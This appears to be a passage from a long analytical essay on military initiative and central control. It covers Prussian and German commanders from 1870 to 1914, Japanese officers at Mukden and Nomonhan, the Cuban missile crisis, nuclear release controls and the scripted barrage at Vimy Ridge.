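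The French withdrew at nightfall. Some 37,000 Prussians had joined the fight by then, although Moltke insists that they never outnumbered the enemy at any one time. He puts the losses at 4,871 Prussians and 4,078 French. About half the French losses were prisoners, so the Prussians had more than twice as many killed and wounded as the French.

Sonnenberger judges that Steinmetz's move ruined the plan to encircle the French just inside their border. Moltke later defended the battle in his history, arguing that a tactical victory "rarely fails to fit in with a strategic design" and that this one stopped Frossard from slipping away unharmed. But Moltke had criticised the frontier battles soon after the war, and his nephew writes in the preface to the history that Moltke thought it a patriotic duty to protect the army's prestige. His later defence is therefore weak evidence that the battle did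 no harm.

His narrative does contain a better defence of Steinmetz and Kameke. By 5 August the cavalry was reporting a French retreat, and Moltke expected the enemy to make a stand behind the Moselle, some 60 kilometres further west. If the French had kept going, Moltke could not have encircled them on the Saar. The two generals deprived him of a chance to do so, but nobody can say how likely it was to succeed.

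A tighter order would have assigned each army its roads and named a line that nobody was to cross before a set day. Moltke soon did something similar by giving the corps detailed orders, which Samuels classes as logistic control. To issue these orders in time, he and the king moved their headquarters forward on 11 August to St Avold, between the First and Second Armies. From then on, only the king could change the assigned roads.

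### Wörth, the same day

In Alsace, the Crown Prince planned to concentrate his army on 6 August and fight Marshal Patrice de MacMahon afterwards. One of his brigade commanders, Walther von Montbary, faced the unoccupied town of Wörth across the river Sauer and thought it prudent to secure a crossing. His riflemen waded over at about seven in the morning, met a large French force, and broke off after half an hour.

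The fighting spread partly because other troops obeyed their orders. The Crown Prince had told a Bavarian division to strike the French flank if it heard artillery at Wörth, which it did. Another corps was soon fighting at the opposite end of the line. Hugo von Kirchbach, whose corps stood in the middle, reasoned that if he did nothing the French could concentrate their whole force against one of his neighbours, so he attacked too.

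The Crown Prince then forbade anything that would bring on a battle. The Bavarians obeyed and pulled back. Kirchbach judged that he could no longer disengage without serious harm and continued the attack on his own responsibility. His corps was now attacking uphill without the flanking support that might have made the attack succeed. Losses that morning might have been lower if the commanders had all obeyed the order or all ignored it.

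MacMahon had not chosen this day for a battle either. According to the French Ministry of Defence's *Reichschoffen Froeschwiller*, the fighting began without his order or even his knowledge, as his subordinates resisted the Bavarians. He nominally commanded three corps but got little more than three divisions into action, about 46,500 men. The Crown Prince had some 125,000 men within reach, and during the afternoon they overwhelmed the French from three sides. The Germans lost about 10,600 men and the French about 15,000, with more than 9,000 of the French captured or missing.

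The Crown Prince's cavalry division had stayed in its quarters because he had not planned a battle, and it arrived at nine in the evening. MacMahon's broken army got away, and its survivors later formed part of a new one at Châlons. A strict ban on crossing the Sauer would have let the Crown Prince fight on the 7th with his whole army and his cavalry, but it would also have given MacMahon another day to bring up reinforcements or leave.

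### Mars-la-Tour, 16 August

Ten days later Constantin von Alvensleben made Kameke's mistake on a larger scale. The main French army, now under Marshal Achille Bazaine, was trying to retreat from Metz to Verdun. A Prussian brigade had attacked its rear on 14 August without orders. The Prussians lost 5,000 men in the battle that followed, which delayed the French retreat by a day. But the Second Army's staff believed that serious fighting on the Moselle was over, so they sent most of their corps west towards the Meuse and only two north to the Verdun road.

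Alvensleben led one of the two, about 30,000 men, and feared that he would arrive too late to catch anyone. On the morning of the 16th he found French troops near the road, took them for a rearguard and attacked. But he had run into Bazaine's entire army, about four times as strong as his corps. When he realised this, he kept attacking so that the French would not discover how few men he had.

By two o'clock he had no reserves left. To stop a French advance on the village of Vionville, some 800 horsemen charged through two lines of infantry and guns, and only half of them came back. The second corps did not give him effective help until after three. Each side lost about 16,000 men, but the Prussians now lay across the southern road to Verdun. Bazaine gave up the march and fell back towards Metz.

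Moltke called it one of the most brilliant achievements of the war. Alvensleben had misread the enemy just as Kameke had, so better initial judgment cannot explain the difference. One reason is that Kameke could have waited for the Second Army to come up while losing little, whereas Alvensleben had only until that afternoon, when Bazaine intended to resume his retreat. In terms of the break-even test, the local gain from attacking was enormous but available for only a few hours.

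Alvensleben was also lucky in his opponent. Bazaine worried above all about losing touch with Metz and kept sending reserves to his left, where an attack was very unlikely. Moltke could find no military reason for this and suspected a political one. A bolder commander might have destroyed the Prussian corps before help came. Even so, a tighter order would probably have made things worse for the Germans, because their headquarters was wrong about where the French were.

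### Steinmetz at Gravelotte, 18 August

Bazaine now took up a strong position on the heights west of Metz. According to William E. Welsh, this gave Moltke another chance at the envelopment he had missed at the border. The Second Army was to find the northern end of the French line and turn it. Steinmetz, facing the southern end across the deep Mance ravine, was to keep the French there busy but not attack in earnest until the Second Army had engaged.

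Steinmetz resented this sort of direction. According to Sonnenberger, he had tried to preserve his independence in the days before the battle by hiding the location of his headquarters.

By mid-afternoon his infantry had taken a fortified farm on the far side of the ravine. Other farms were burning, and the French guns had almost stopped. From where he stood, it looked as if he only had to follow up. At four o'clock he sent fresh infantry across, with four batteries and a cavalry division behind them on a narrow road. The French infantry and guns then opened fire again. One battery lost the crews of four guns almost immediately. The cavalry found nothing it could charge and rode back, and French skirmishers chased the Prussians to the edge of the woods.

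Sonnenberger calls this unnecessary slaughter, since the decisive attack in the north had not yet begun. Steinmetz was not the only one to blame. At about six the king ordered the First Army forward again and gave Steinmetz a fresh corps, which also achieved little. Moltke later wrote that the chief of the general staff, meaning himself, was on the spot and should not have permitted it.

In the north, the commander of the Guard Corps sent his men up a bare slope towards the village of St Privat, although the Saxons who were to attack it from the side needed at least another hour. Five battalions lost all their officers within about half an hour. The Saxons then arrived, the village fell, and the French right gave way. By Moltke's figures, the Germans lost 20,584 men that day and the French about 13,000.

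A tighter order here could have forbidden the infantry to cross the ravine or climb the slope until the Saxons were in place. It would have been easy to write and would have saved lives, but it would have been harder to enforce, because the front was about seven miles long and the king's party could see nothing of its own left wing. Steinmetz lost his command during the siege of Metz that followed. Larousse's *Karl Friedrich von Steinmetz* attributes this to insubordination.

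### What Woide made of it

Karl Woide, the Russian general who called initiative a double-edged sword, wrote two volumes on why the Germans won in 1870. The Strategy Bridge's *A Russian General, the First Advocate of Auftragstaktik* quotes his main explanation, the "officially recognized and obligatory independence of the subordinate leaders". He thought this independence multiplied the force of the high command's decisions. The French knew nothing of it, and encountered it as they would a newly perfected weapon.

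Spicheren partly supports his view. Three French divisions set out to help Frossard, and only two arrived, after the fighting had ended. Prussian generals blundered into battles, but their neighbours usually came to help. Initiative was only part of the reason for the Germans' success, though. They also fielded more men and organised them much better, and Moltke repeatedly credits his artillery with rescuing attacks that the infantry had begun too early.

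Woide wanted initiative to be a duty throughout the army, but he distinguished it from simply marching to the sound of the guns. That distinction is hard to make in cases like that of Kameke's neighbours, who saved a division by enlarging a battle that Moltke had not wanted. Woide thought the common purpose should guide such decisions, and that this required superiors to change their methods completely.

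The German army did write down limits of the kind Woide wanted. Under the drill regulations of 1906, officers had to depart from an order that events had made obsolete, and take full responsibility for doing so. The same passage criticised officers who made arbitrary decisions without regard to their part in the larger operation. The 1910 guidance for large formations kept the old rule that smaller units should march to the guns, but senior commanders were to think first about the effect on the whole campaign.

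But the same army considered passivity a worse fault than a wrong decision. Sigg concluded that the higher commanders consistently used their freedom to go well beyond their orders, according to Stahel's summary of his findings in *Auftragstaktik (Mission Command)*.

### François in East Prussia, August 1914

General Bruno von François led Kameke's first assault at Spicheren and died there after being shot five times. In August 1914 his son Hermann commanded a corps in East Prussia, where one German army faced two Russian armies separated by a chain of lakes. The German army's commander, Maximilian von Prittwitz, planned to let the Russians advance deep into the province and then defeat their armies one at a time.

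François saw Russians about to enter the province his corps came from. On 17 August he attacked them at Stallupönen, close to the border, against orders to stay back. He did not tell Prittwitz, whose headquarters learned of the battle when François's artillery asked for more ammunition. He won and took some 3,000 prisoners, but then had to retreat.

His success and urging helped persuade Prittwitz to attack at Gumbinnen on 20 August instead of waiting in a prepared position. François again did well on his wing, but the corps in the centre broke down with heavy losses. Sonnenberger counts Gumbinnen as a Russian defeat, which is too generous to the Germans. When Prittwitz heard that the second Russian army had crossed the border to the south, he panicked and announced a retreat behind the Vistula, which would have given up the whole province. The high command replaced him with Paul von Hindenburg,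 with Erich Ludendorff as chief of staff.

The new commanders turned against the southern Russian army, and Ludendorff ordered François to break its left flank. François put off the attack because much of his artillery and ammunition was still on the railway. Ludendorff had to press him twice. On 27 August, with his guns in place, François broke through. The next day he disregarded an instruction to turn north and help a neighbouring unit, and drove east behind the Russians, cutting off their retreat. The Germans took about 92,000 prisoners in what became known as the battle of Tannenberg.

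François acted on his own judgment at both Stallupönen and Tannenberg, but his knowledge differed. At Stallupönen, the only thing he knew about the campaign that Prittwitz did not was that he was fighting a battle, and he did not report it. At Tannenberg, he knew the state of his guns better than Ludendorff did. A stop line and a duty to report before attacking would have prevented the battle at Stallupönen. Strict obedience at Tannenberg would have sent infantry forward without enough artillery, and might have left the Russians a gap to escape through.

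### Rupprecht in Lorraine

Germany made its main effort in the west in 1914. Under a modified version of Schlieffen's plan, three armies on the right would swing through Belgium into the French left flank and press the French back towards Switzerland. Crown Prince Rupprecht of Bavaria commanded two armies in Lorraine, at the other end of the line. He was to tie down French troops there, and the high command hoped these troops would follow him east far enough to expose their flanks.

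By mid-August Rupprecht thought he could beat the enemy in front of him, and his troops disliked retreating, so he asked to attack. The staff of Helmuth von Moltke the Younger, the elder Moltke's nephew and now chief of the general staff, neither approved nor forbade the attack and left Rupprecht to take the responsibility. This is close to what Samuels calls umpiring, because the staff left the decision to Rupprecht even though they knew best how Lorraine fitted into the whole campaign.

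Rupprecht attacked on 20 August and won at Morhange, where the French lost perhaps 20,000 men. But the attack pushed the French back onto fortified heights around Nancy, which they could hold with fewer troops, and they later sent several corps west by rail. Plainly refusing Rupprecht permission to attack might have kept them forward and exposed for longer. Moltke probably would not have used that opportunity well, since he then approved a frontal offensive, with heavy losses, against the French fortress line.

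### Kluck's turn and Hentsch's journey

Alexander von Kluck's First Army had the longest march, on the outer edge of the right wing. Moltke directed the campaign from Koblenz and then Luxembourg, partly to keep the emperor from interfering in daily operations. He was too far back to coordinate three armies. At first he left much of the coordination to Karl von Bülow, who commanded the Second Army beside Kluck, but on 27 August he made Kluck independent again. On 1 and 2 September he received no reports from either commander.

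On the evening of the 2nd Moltke changed the plan. Bülow was to envelop the French, and Kluck was to follow him and guard the flank towards Paris. Kluck had already turned south-east, passing east of Paris, because he saw a chance to hit the retreating French Fifth Army in the flank. This was not simply disobedience, since Bülow had asked him a few days earlier to turn inwards and the high command had not objected. But Kluck was ahead of Bülow, and to follow him he would have had to stop and let the French go. He kept going and left a single reserve corps facing Paris.

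According to Sonnenberger, Kluck's decision blocked Bülow's advance and exposed the whole German right to an attack from Paris. Moltke ordered both armies to halt and told the Third Army to close up on their left. Its commander had decided to rest his men on 5 September and kept to that decision even after the order came, which widened a gap to 30 kilometres. The French attacked from Paris the same day. Kluck pulled his corps back to meet them, which opened a second gap between him and Bülow. British and French troops began to move into it.

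Moltke sent a staff officer, Lieutenant Colonel Richard Hentsch, to see what was happening. Hentsch left Luxembourg by car on 8 September with oral instructions whose exact content is still disputed. He found Bülow gloomy about his open flank and ready to retreat. On the 9th he reached Kluck's headquarters, where the staff believed they were winning their own battle. Without speaking to Kluck, he told the chief of staff in the high command's name that the First Army must retreat too. Sonnenberger attributes the decision to Moltke, but the armies were already retreating when Moltke confirmed it. A wartime inquiry later accepted that Hentsch had acted within his powers.

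A tighter, written order stating when Hentsch could call a retreat might have protected his reputation, but he would still have found the gap and Bülow preparing to leave. If Bülow retreated alone, the First Army risked encirclement. A tighter order to Kluck, obeyed on 3 September, could have mattered more. The French would have met most of an army outside Paris instead of one corps, and the second gap might never have opened.

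Too much freedom therefore helps explain the Marne, but Kluck was no more wilful than Steinmetz. The elder Moltke had coped with Steinmetz by moving forward and directing each corps himself. His nephew stayed more than 200 kilometres behind the First Army, with poor radio links, and his orders were out of date by the time they arrived. Kluck learned the general situation only on 5 September, during an earlier visit by Hentsch. Had he known it sooner, he might still have gambled, but he would have better understood the risk.

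Better communications would probably not have won the campaign either. By late August Kluck's army was exhausted, 140 kilometres beyond its railhead and too weak to pass west of Paris as Schlieffen had imagined. If it passed to the east, it had to leave the city, a fortress full of troops, on its flank. The French were falling back on their own railways and could bring men to that flank faster than the Germans could march. Closer control might have spared the Germans the retreat of 9 September, but they would still have lacked the troops and supplies to encircle the French army.

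## When initiative outran political control

Steinmetz and Kluck upset plans in wars their governments had already chosen to fight. But an officer who opens fire at a border in peacetime, or during a crisis, may start a war his government has not chosen.

### How a local act commits a government

The trouble often begins with a task that an officer can interpret broadly. A government may tell a garrison to guard a railway, for example, and the commander may decide that the best way to do so is to attack whoever threatens it. Once his troops have fought, the government has to back them or disown them. Yorck put his king in this position at Tauroggen, and in Lebanon in 1982 the Israeli army went far beyond the limit that most ministers thought they had approved.

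Anderson (2022), in *Push and Pull on the Periphery*, found that nearly a quarter of important territorial expansions by great powers began without authorisation from the centre. His book *Inadvertent Expansion* traces them to the two conditions behind the delegation models: the people on the spot know more than the capital and want something different. An officer on the frontier sees the local threat every day but little of the diplomatic risk. Once he has taken the territory, it is hard to give back because the resources used to take it are already spent, the public and political elites rally behind him, and national honour is at stake. The main reason to give it back is the danger of a clash with other powers.

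Suppose a cabinet values a province at 40, on an arbitrary scale, and expects to lose 20 in taking it. It will order an attack only if it puts the danger from other powers below 20. An officer then takes the province without asking. The 20 is now lost either way, and withdrawing would add a loss of 15 in humiliation and trouble at home, so the cabinet does better to keep the province unless the danger exceeds 55. If the danger is between 20 and 55, the officer has made the cabinet accept a risk it would have refused the day before, even though it values the province the same.

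A superior can try to pick more obedient officers, punish those who disobey or watch them all more closely. Empires had too many remote posts to fill to be so selective, and public enthusiasm often protected officers who disobeyed from punishment. Close supervision required fast communications. Shortly before a subordinate conquered Zululand on his own initiative in 1879, the British colonial secretary complained that he could not really control the man without a telegraph. By 1931 Tokyo had telegraph links to all its forces on the Asian mainland, but it still lost control of them.

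### Mukden, 1931

Japan's Kwantung Army protected a leased territory at the southern tip of Manchuria, in north-eastern China, and the railway that ran inland from it. It had 10,400 men, compared with about 250,000 under Zhang Xueliang, who ruled Manchuria. Two of the army's staff officers, Ishiwara Kanji and Itagaki Seishiro, wanted to conquer the whole region, while Prime Minister Wakatsuki Reijiro and most of his cabinet wanted to settle disputes with China by negotiation. *Inadvertent Expansion* describes how the two officers linked their operations so that each would set off the next, making the series hard to stop. They still needed a pretext, and Ishiwara wrote in May 1931 that the army could create one with a plot and "force the nation to go along".

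Rumours reached Tokyo, and on 15 September the War Ministry sent Major General Tatekawa Yoshitsugu to stop any plot. An accomplice at army headquarters cabled a warning, so the plotters brought the attack forward from 27 September to the 18th, the day Tatekawa was due. Itagaki had him taken to a restaurant, where he eventually passed out. *Planning for War* (2020) holds that Tatekawa timed his arrival so that the plot could go ahead, and notes that nobody reprimanded him.

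At 10.20 that night a lieutenant set off a charge on the railway just north of Mukden. The conspirators blamed Chinese soldiers, and a Japanese battalion attacked a barracks that housed as many as 10,000 of Zhang's men. Zhang had ordered his troops not to resist. By three the next afternoon the Japanese held Mukden and Changchun, the railway's northern terminus.

The army's task was to protect the railway, so an attack on it would have justified using force. Anyone who believed the report of an attack could think that the army had done its job. Tokyo had few other reports, since its consulates in Manchuria had small staffs and often relied on the army for news.

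The cabinet met at eight the next morning and decided to contain the fighting, but the war minister did not pass on the order until six that evening. The Kwantung Army had asked for help from the Japanese army in Korea, then a Japanese colony. Sending troops from Korea into China required the emperor's approval, and the general staff told the commander there, Hayashi Senjuro, to wait, but on 21 September he sent a brigade across the border. Under the army's penal code, a commander who unnecessarily moved troops beyond his authority could face the death penalty. The cabinet instead agreed the next day to pay for the expedition. The emperor approved it afterward with a warning to be more careful, and Hayashi became prime minister in 1937.

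The cabinet's main reason for restraint was the risk of a foreign response, which faded as the weeks passed. The Soviet Union stayed out and the other powers reacted mildly. The government fell in December, and under its more expansionist successor a puppet state, Manchukuo, replaced Zhang's regime on 1 March 1932.

Tokyo also gave way because the army's chiefs, according to *Planning for War*, wanted Manchuria too and mainly objected to subordinates taking the decision. The same essay says the army then rewarded imitators. In 1935 Sakai Takashi, a colonel in northern China, had several newspaper editors murdered, blamed Chinese extremists and used the killings to extend Japanese control. The army promoted him to major general. When Ishiwara, by then on the general staff, tried in 1936 to stop the Kwantung Army from meddling in Inner Mongolia, younger officers reportedly told him they were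 only following his example.

### Nomonhan, 1939

Japan placed Manchukuo's western border on the Halha river, while the Soviet Union and its Mongolian allies placed it some way to the east, near the village of Nomonhan. In April 1939 the Kwantung Army's staff issued its own rules for such disputes, which Major Tsuji Masanobu had helped to write. According to *The Kwantung Army and the Nomonhan Incident* (Otterstedt, 2000), the rules let local commanders fix the border themselves where it was unclear. Commanders were to attack intruders regardless of relative strength, could enter Soviet territory temporarily to trap them, and were not to worry about the consequences. The high command in Tokyo neither approved the rules nor commented on them.

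These rules amounted to a mission order without limits. They also let divisional commanders decide where the border of Japan's ally lay, a decision that belonged to the government.

In May a division commander applied them to some Mongolian cavalry east of the river, and Soviet and Mongolian troops wiped out the unit he sent. The Kwantung Army's chief of staff had reported the first clash to Tokyo in a telegram now held by JACAR, a Japanese archive of official records. But in June, after Soviet bombers struck inside Manchukuo, two operations officers persuaded him that there was no time to ask Tokyo before retaliating. On 23 June the command agreed to bomb an air base inside Mongolia and sent word to Tokyo by the slowest courier available. Tokyo learned of the plan by other means and sent an officer to intervene, but he arrived too late because the commander had brought the raid forward to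 avoid a countermanding order. The aircraft attacked on 27 June, so the army had had four days to ask.

On 29 June Tokyo withdrew the permission to cross the border that the Kwantung Army had given itself. The army crossed the Halha on 2 July anyway, supplied its troops over a single pontoon bridge and had to bring them back within days. In *Nomonhan*, Drea (1981) puts Japanese losses at more than 5,000 killed or wounded by 25 July. When the general staff proposed giving up the disputed ground if necessary, the army's chief of staff replied that it could not abandon a place where thousands of heroes had died. Past losses thus influenced the army's decisions as well as the government's.

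On 20 August General Georgy Zhukov attacked with tanks on both flanks and encircled the Japanese division. The Kwantung Army was planning a new offensive when Tokyo stopped it with an imperial order on 3 September. Otterstedt gives Japanese losses as more than 17,000 killed or wounded and Soviet losses as more than 9,000, but later evidence from Russian archives puts the Soviet figure at about 25,000. The Japanese still lost the ground and most of a division. Tokyo replaced the army's leaders and took back the authority to commit troops.

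The officers of 1939 had behaved much like those of 1931. The main difference was that the opponent fought back in 1939 and made the conquest too hard to keep. A government that relies on defeat to correct its local commanders discovers only when they lose that they are out of control.

### What the Japanese took from Germany

Japanese doctrine called acting on one's own authority *dokudan senko*. *Inadvertent Expansion* uses the term for the army's constitutional independence from the cabinet, but Otterstedt defines it as initiative in an emergency when time is short and communications are poor, a definition that fits the manuals better. The idea could have come from Germany. The Army War College opened under German influence in 1883, and Major Klemens Meckel of the German army was one of its first teachers. The Japanese infantry regulations of 1891 closely followed the German ones of 1888,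 which favoured orders that state a purpose.

The Japanese also copied the restraints on initiative. Their field manual of 1938 would not have justified the Mukden plot. It told officers that independent decisions do not conflict with obedience in spirit, and that an officer must always discern his superior's intention and judge the wider situation.

Much of what went wrong had Japanese causes. The samurai who brought down the old regime in 1868 had become national heroes, and courts often treated officers leniently if they had broken the law out of sincere loyalty to the emperor. Otterstedt also points to *gekokujo*, the domination of seniors by juniors, for which Tsuji was notorious. The army also demanded absolute obedience from the ranks and excused soldiers who carried out even illegal orders, so a rebellious major could defy Tokyo and still count on his own men. The Japanese army took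 its vocabulary of initiative from Germany, but the Japanese government was not strong enough to enforce the limits.

### Cuba, 27 October 1962

In 1962 the Soviet Union secretly sent nuclear missiles and some 42,000 troops to Cuba under General Issa Pliyev. American U-2 spy planes photographed the missile sites, and President John F. Kennedy announced a naval blockade on 22 October. Moscow told Pliyev to prepare to repel an attack with everything except his nuclear weapons.

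By the 26th Pliyev expected American air strikes at any moment, and he told Moscow that he would use his air defences against them. The next morning a U-2 spent more than an hour over the island. On Fidel Castro's orders, Cuban gunners were already firing at low-flying American aircraft. Pliyev's deputy for air defence, Stepan Grechko, could not reach Pliyev by telephone and feared that the U-2 would carry home photographs of Soviet positions. Grechko and another deputy, Leonid Garbuz, ordered a missile battery to fire, and it shot down the plane, killing the pilot.

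The two generals had minutes to decide, tried to ask first, and reported what they had done. They could not know that Moscow and Washington were exchanging terms for a settlement, or that Kennedy's advisers had agreed four days earlier that American aircraft should destroy any missile site that brought down a U-2. Some of those advisers took the shot for a deliberate escalation by the Kremlin. Kennedy held off the reprisal, and the Soviet defence minister, Rodion Malinovsky, merely told the commanders in Cuba that they had been hasty. In terms of the break-even test, the generals could estimate the value of the photographs but not the harm that firing might do.

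That evening American destroyers forced a Soviet submarine, B-59, to the surface in the Atlantic. It carried one nuclear torpedo, which had no lock controlled by Moscow. The destroyers had been dropping small practice charges as a signal to come up. Washington had sent Moscow a description of the signals, but the submariners said they never received it. The air on board was foul, the temperature had passed 45 degrees, and the boat had been out of radio contact for hours.

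Accounts differ on what happened next. Vadim Orlov, who led a radio intelligence team aboard, recalled decades later that the captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought war might have begun and ordered the nuclear torpedo made ready. Orlov said that the political officer and Vasily Arkhipov, the flotilla's chief of staff, helped to calm Savitsky. Popular retellings turned this into a formal vote of three officers, in which only Arkhipov refused. Other veterans of the flotilla doubted Orlov's story. Arkhipov said in 1997 that the danger came after the boat had surfaced, when American aircraft fired past the conning tower and blinded the men on it with searchlights. He said the captain might have dived at once, believing he was under attack, but he did not describe a vote or a veto.

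The captains also disagreed about their orders. Some remembered an admiral telling them before they sailed that they could use the nuclear torpedo if the Americans holed their boats, and others remembered that only Moscow could release it. Whichever version is right, the captains left port with different understandings of the most important limit on their authority.

### Insubordination or initiative?

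Defenders of mission command can object that most of these men were simply insubordinate and lacked the mutual trust with their superiors that *Mission Command in Networked Forces* (Kikuchi, 2024) calls essential to mission command. The U.S. Army's rule for departing from orders separates the cases fairly well.

| Decision | Did it serve the superiors' known aim? | Was there time to ask? | Did the officers report honestly? |
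|---|---|---|---|
| Ishiwara and Itagaki at Mukden | No | Yes | No |
| Hayashi's crossing from Korea | No | Yes, and headquarters said wait | Yes |
| The air raid of June 1939 | No | Yes, four days | No |
| Grechko and Garbuz, the U-2 | They could think so | Very little | Yes |

The objection therefore holds for the Japanese cases. Ishiwara knew his government's intent and set out to defeat it, so a better statement of that intent would have made no difference.

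The argument that mission command, properly defined, excludes disobedience does not hold for the U-2 shootdown. Grechko and Garbuz acted much as officers following a good manual would, yet their decision could have started a war. The definition also gives a superior little help in judging a report from the frontier, because an honest officer and a plotter will both say that the situation left no choice.

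*Planning for War* also gives a reason not to overestimate the wisdom of central control. After the summer of 1937, Japan's ministers and senior commanders made the main decisions for war through the proper channels. They expanded the war in China over the objections of Ishiwara and others, and in 1941 they chose to fight the United States.

### Escalation without disobedience

A war can also widen when every officer follows orders. In *Inadvertent Escalation* (1991), the political scientist Barry Posen examined how a conventional war between NATO and the Soviet Union might turn nuclear without either side intending it. His main example was the US Navy's plan to send attack submarines into the Barents Sea to hunt Soviet submarines and so protect the Atlantic shipping routes. Some of the Soviet submarines they would have hunted carried nuclear missiles. As Soviet leaders lost those submarines,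 they could not have known whether the Americans were fighting a conventional campaign or preparing a nuclear first strike, and they might have used their remaining missiles before they lost them too.

Posen blamed each side's difficulty in telling defensive measures from offensive ones, the confusion of war, and the preference of military organisations for attack and for freedom from civilian interference. Detailed orders do not solve any of these problems. A submarine captain who followed a prescribed route into the Barents Sea would have caused the same alarm as one who chose his own. Political leaders have to examine how an operation will look to the other side before they issue orders.

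In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), a study of how organisations handle nuclear weapons day to day, Scott Sagan found a string of near misses during the Cuban missile crisis in which routine procedures interacted in ways nobody had foreseen. On the night of 25 October, a guard at an airfield in Minnesota shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and set off alarms across the region. At a base in Wisconsin the wrong bell rang, and pilots ran to fighters armed with nuclear missiles, believing that war had begun. An officer drove onto the runway and flashed his headlights to stop them.

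No nuclear weapon went off in any of Sagan's cases, and nobody tested Posen's scenario. Their books show how such a war could start, but not how likely it was. The Wisconsin episode also offers some support for initiative, since obedience to the alarm created the danger and one man's quick action ended it.

### Rules, reserved decisions and release codes

States have mostly responded by limiting what local commanders may decide, rather than prescribing everything they do. Rules of engagement state when troops may use force and against whom. They usually leave a commander free to defend the unit against an attack, or against clear signs that one is coming, and require permission for anything further. Superiors also keep some decisions for themselves, known as reserved decisions, such as whether to cross a border or bomb an airfield in a third country. Both kinds of limit work like the 800-metre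 limit at the bridge, but overstepping them even once can do more harm than any number of local gains could offset.

Nuclear weapons are under the strictest version, positive release, which reverses command by negation because nobody may act until an order arrives. From the late 1950s, American bombers on alert flew towards their targets as far as a set point and turned back unless they received a coded message to go on. In June 1962 Kennedy ordered electronic locks for American nuclear weapons based in Europe, so that troops could not arm them without a code from above. The Soviet Union also kept the decision in its capital. Its defence ministry had drafted an order that would have let Pliyev use short-range nuclear weapons against an invasion if he lost contact with Moscow, but Malinovsky did not sign it, and on 27 October Moscow repeated that Pliyev could not fire any of them without its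 permission.

All these limits slow a response, and a ship under attack may have no time to spare. But any rule that helps a captain fire in time also raises the risk of firing by mistake. In May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft fired two missiles at the American frigate *Stark* in the Persian Gulf and killed 37 sailors. The rules allowed the captain to defend the ship, but he did not act in time. The navy then made it clearer that captains need not wait for the enemy to shoot first. In July 1988 the cruiser *Vincennes* mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people aboard. The new emphasis was only one of several causes, along with a skirmish on the surface and a crew that misread its own displays.

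Positive release has a worse problem, because an enemy can defeat it by killing the few people who hold the codes or by cutting their communications. President Dwight Eisenhower had already faced this in the 1950s, and secretly authorised some senior commanders to use nuclear weapons if an attack came and they could not reach him in time. They would have had to judge for themselves whether the attack was real and whether silence from Washington meant the president was dead.

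## Where scripted operations did better

Positive release takes one decision away from the people on the spot. In some battles, planners have decided much more, setting in advance where thousands of soldiers should be at each minute. This can work better than initiative when many units depend on one another's timing, the planners know where the enemy is, and a unit that leaves its place may come under fire from its own side. An attack behind a creeping barrage is the extreme case.

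### The creeping barrage at Vimy Ridge

On the Western Front, defenders sheltered in deep dug-outs during a bombardment and ran up to their machine guns when it stopped, so the attackers had to reach the trench before them. Gunners therefore learned to lay a line of shells just ahead of their own infantry and move it forward at a slow walking pace, which kept the defenders underground until the attackers had almost reached them.

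The four divisions of the Canadian Corps, under the British general Julian Byng, attacked Vimy Ridge in northern France this way on 9 April 1917. The barrage worked as follows:

1. Every artillery unit received maps and exact timings for each change of range, as Coudenys describes on the blog of Canada's national archives. The gunners could rarely see the infantry, so they fired by the clock.
2. At 5.30 a.m. the field guns opened fire on the foremost German trenches. The artillery blog Northumbrian Gunner (2017) gives the rate as three rounds a minute for three minutes.
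3. The guns slowed to two rounds a minute and moved their fire forward by 100 yards, or about 90 metres, every three minutes. The infantry walked close behind.
4. When the infantry reached an objective, the guns kept firing on a fixed line beyond it while the troops dug in and fresh units came up.
5. At a set time the shells moved on again, and the fresh units followed.

The planners drew the objectives on the map as coloured lines. They allowed 35 minutes to reach the Black Line, behind the forward German trenches, then a 40-minute pause and 20 minutes to reach the Red Line. Two divisions would stop there. After two and a half hours the other two would go on to the Blue Line, pause for 96 minutes and finish at the Brown Line. The actual times below come from *How precision planning made Canada's Vimy Ridge victory possible* (Maclean's) and *Zero Hour, "Oh" Five Thirty* (Valour Canada). They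 exclude the 4th Division, which ran into trouble.

| Line | Planned | In Canadian hands |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 6.05 a.m. | 6.15 to 6.25 a.m. |
| Red | 7.05 a.m. | 7.00 to 8.00 a.m. |
| Brown | 1.18 p.m. | by 3 p.m. |

Suppose a company should follow about 60 metres behind a barrage that moves 30 metres a minute on average. If the company were two minutes early, it would be level with the shells. If it were five minutes early, it would be 90 metres beyond them and would have had to walk through them to get there. The gunners would keep firing because they would not know it was there. The Government of Canada's history of the battle quotes a report that some "too impetuous" men ran into the barrage and probably became casualties.

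A company five minutes late would be 210 metres behind the barrage. Canadians who kept up reached the dug-outs within half a minute of the barrage moving on, and threw in grenades before the defenders could get out. The late company would give the defenders five and a half minutes, plenty of time to climb five or ten metres of stairs and set up a machine gun. Even walking one and a half times as fast as the barrage, it would need ten minutes to catch up, over mud and shell holes.

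The pauses dealt with much of this problem. Three divisions reached the Black Line 10 to 20 minutes late but still had at least 20 minutes before the next advance. But nothing could protect a company that advanced early. It would gain a few minutes and almost certainly lose men to its own side's artillery, so under the test of D against p × C it should almost never do so.

The 4th Division had the steepest ground, around Hill 145, and had asked the gunners to spare a few German trenches there. The division regretted that request when heavy fire broke up its attack. The hill did not fall until the next afternoon, and the last German position on the ridge held out until 12 April. The corps suffered 10,602 casualties, including 3,598 dead.

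The timetable was only one reason for the victory. The Canadians had more than twice as many guns per metre of front as the British had had on the Somme, and had located most of the German batteries. The Germans also stayed where the planners expected them. Their army had just adopted a deeper defence, in which troops could fall back under heavy fire and then counterattack without waiting for orders. But the commanders at Vimy kept their old, shallow lines, partly because the ridge was too narrow for anything else, and left their reserves six hours' march away. The new defence would have made it harder for the Canadians to predict where the fighting would be at a given time.

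### What the planners left to the troops

The script fixed when and where the infantry should move, but not how to deal with a surviving machine gun. In December 1916 the Canadians had reorganised their platoons so that each had its own riflemen, grenade throwers and light machine gun. A platoon could now take a position without sending for specialists.

The platoons also had to be able to continue without their officers. The troops practised for weeks on ground marked with tape to represent the German trenches, while mounted officers with flags rode ahead at the speed of the barrage. The corps handed out 40,000 maps, so the men still knew the plan if their lieutenant was killed. This mattered in the 16th Battalion, where 20 of the 30 officers were killed or wounded. Private William Milne of that battalion crawled up to one machine gun and silenced it with grenades, then put a second out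 of action before he died later that day.

Byng also told his divisions what to do if part of the attack stalled. A unit whose neighbour was held up was to guard its own flank and keep going, and reserves were to follow the units that had succeeded. When a Scottish division on the far right fell behind, a Canadian battalion turned one company through ninety degrees to cover the gap, and the barrage schedule did not have to change.

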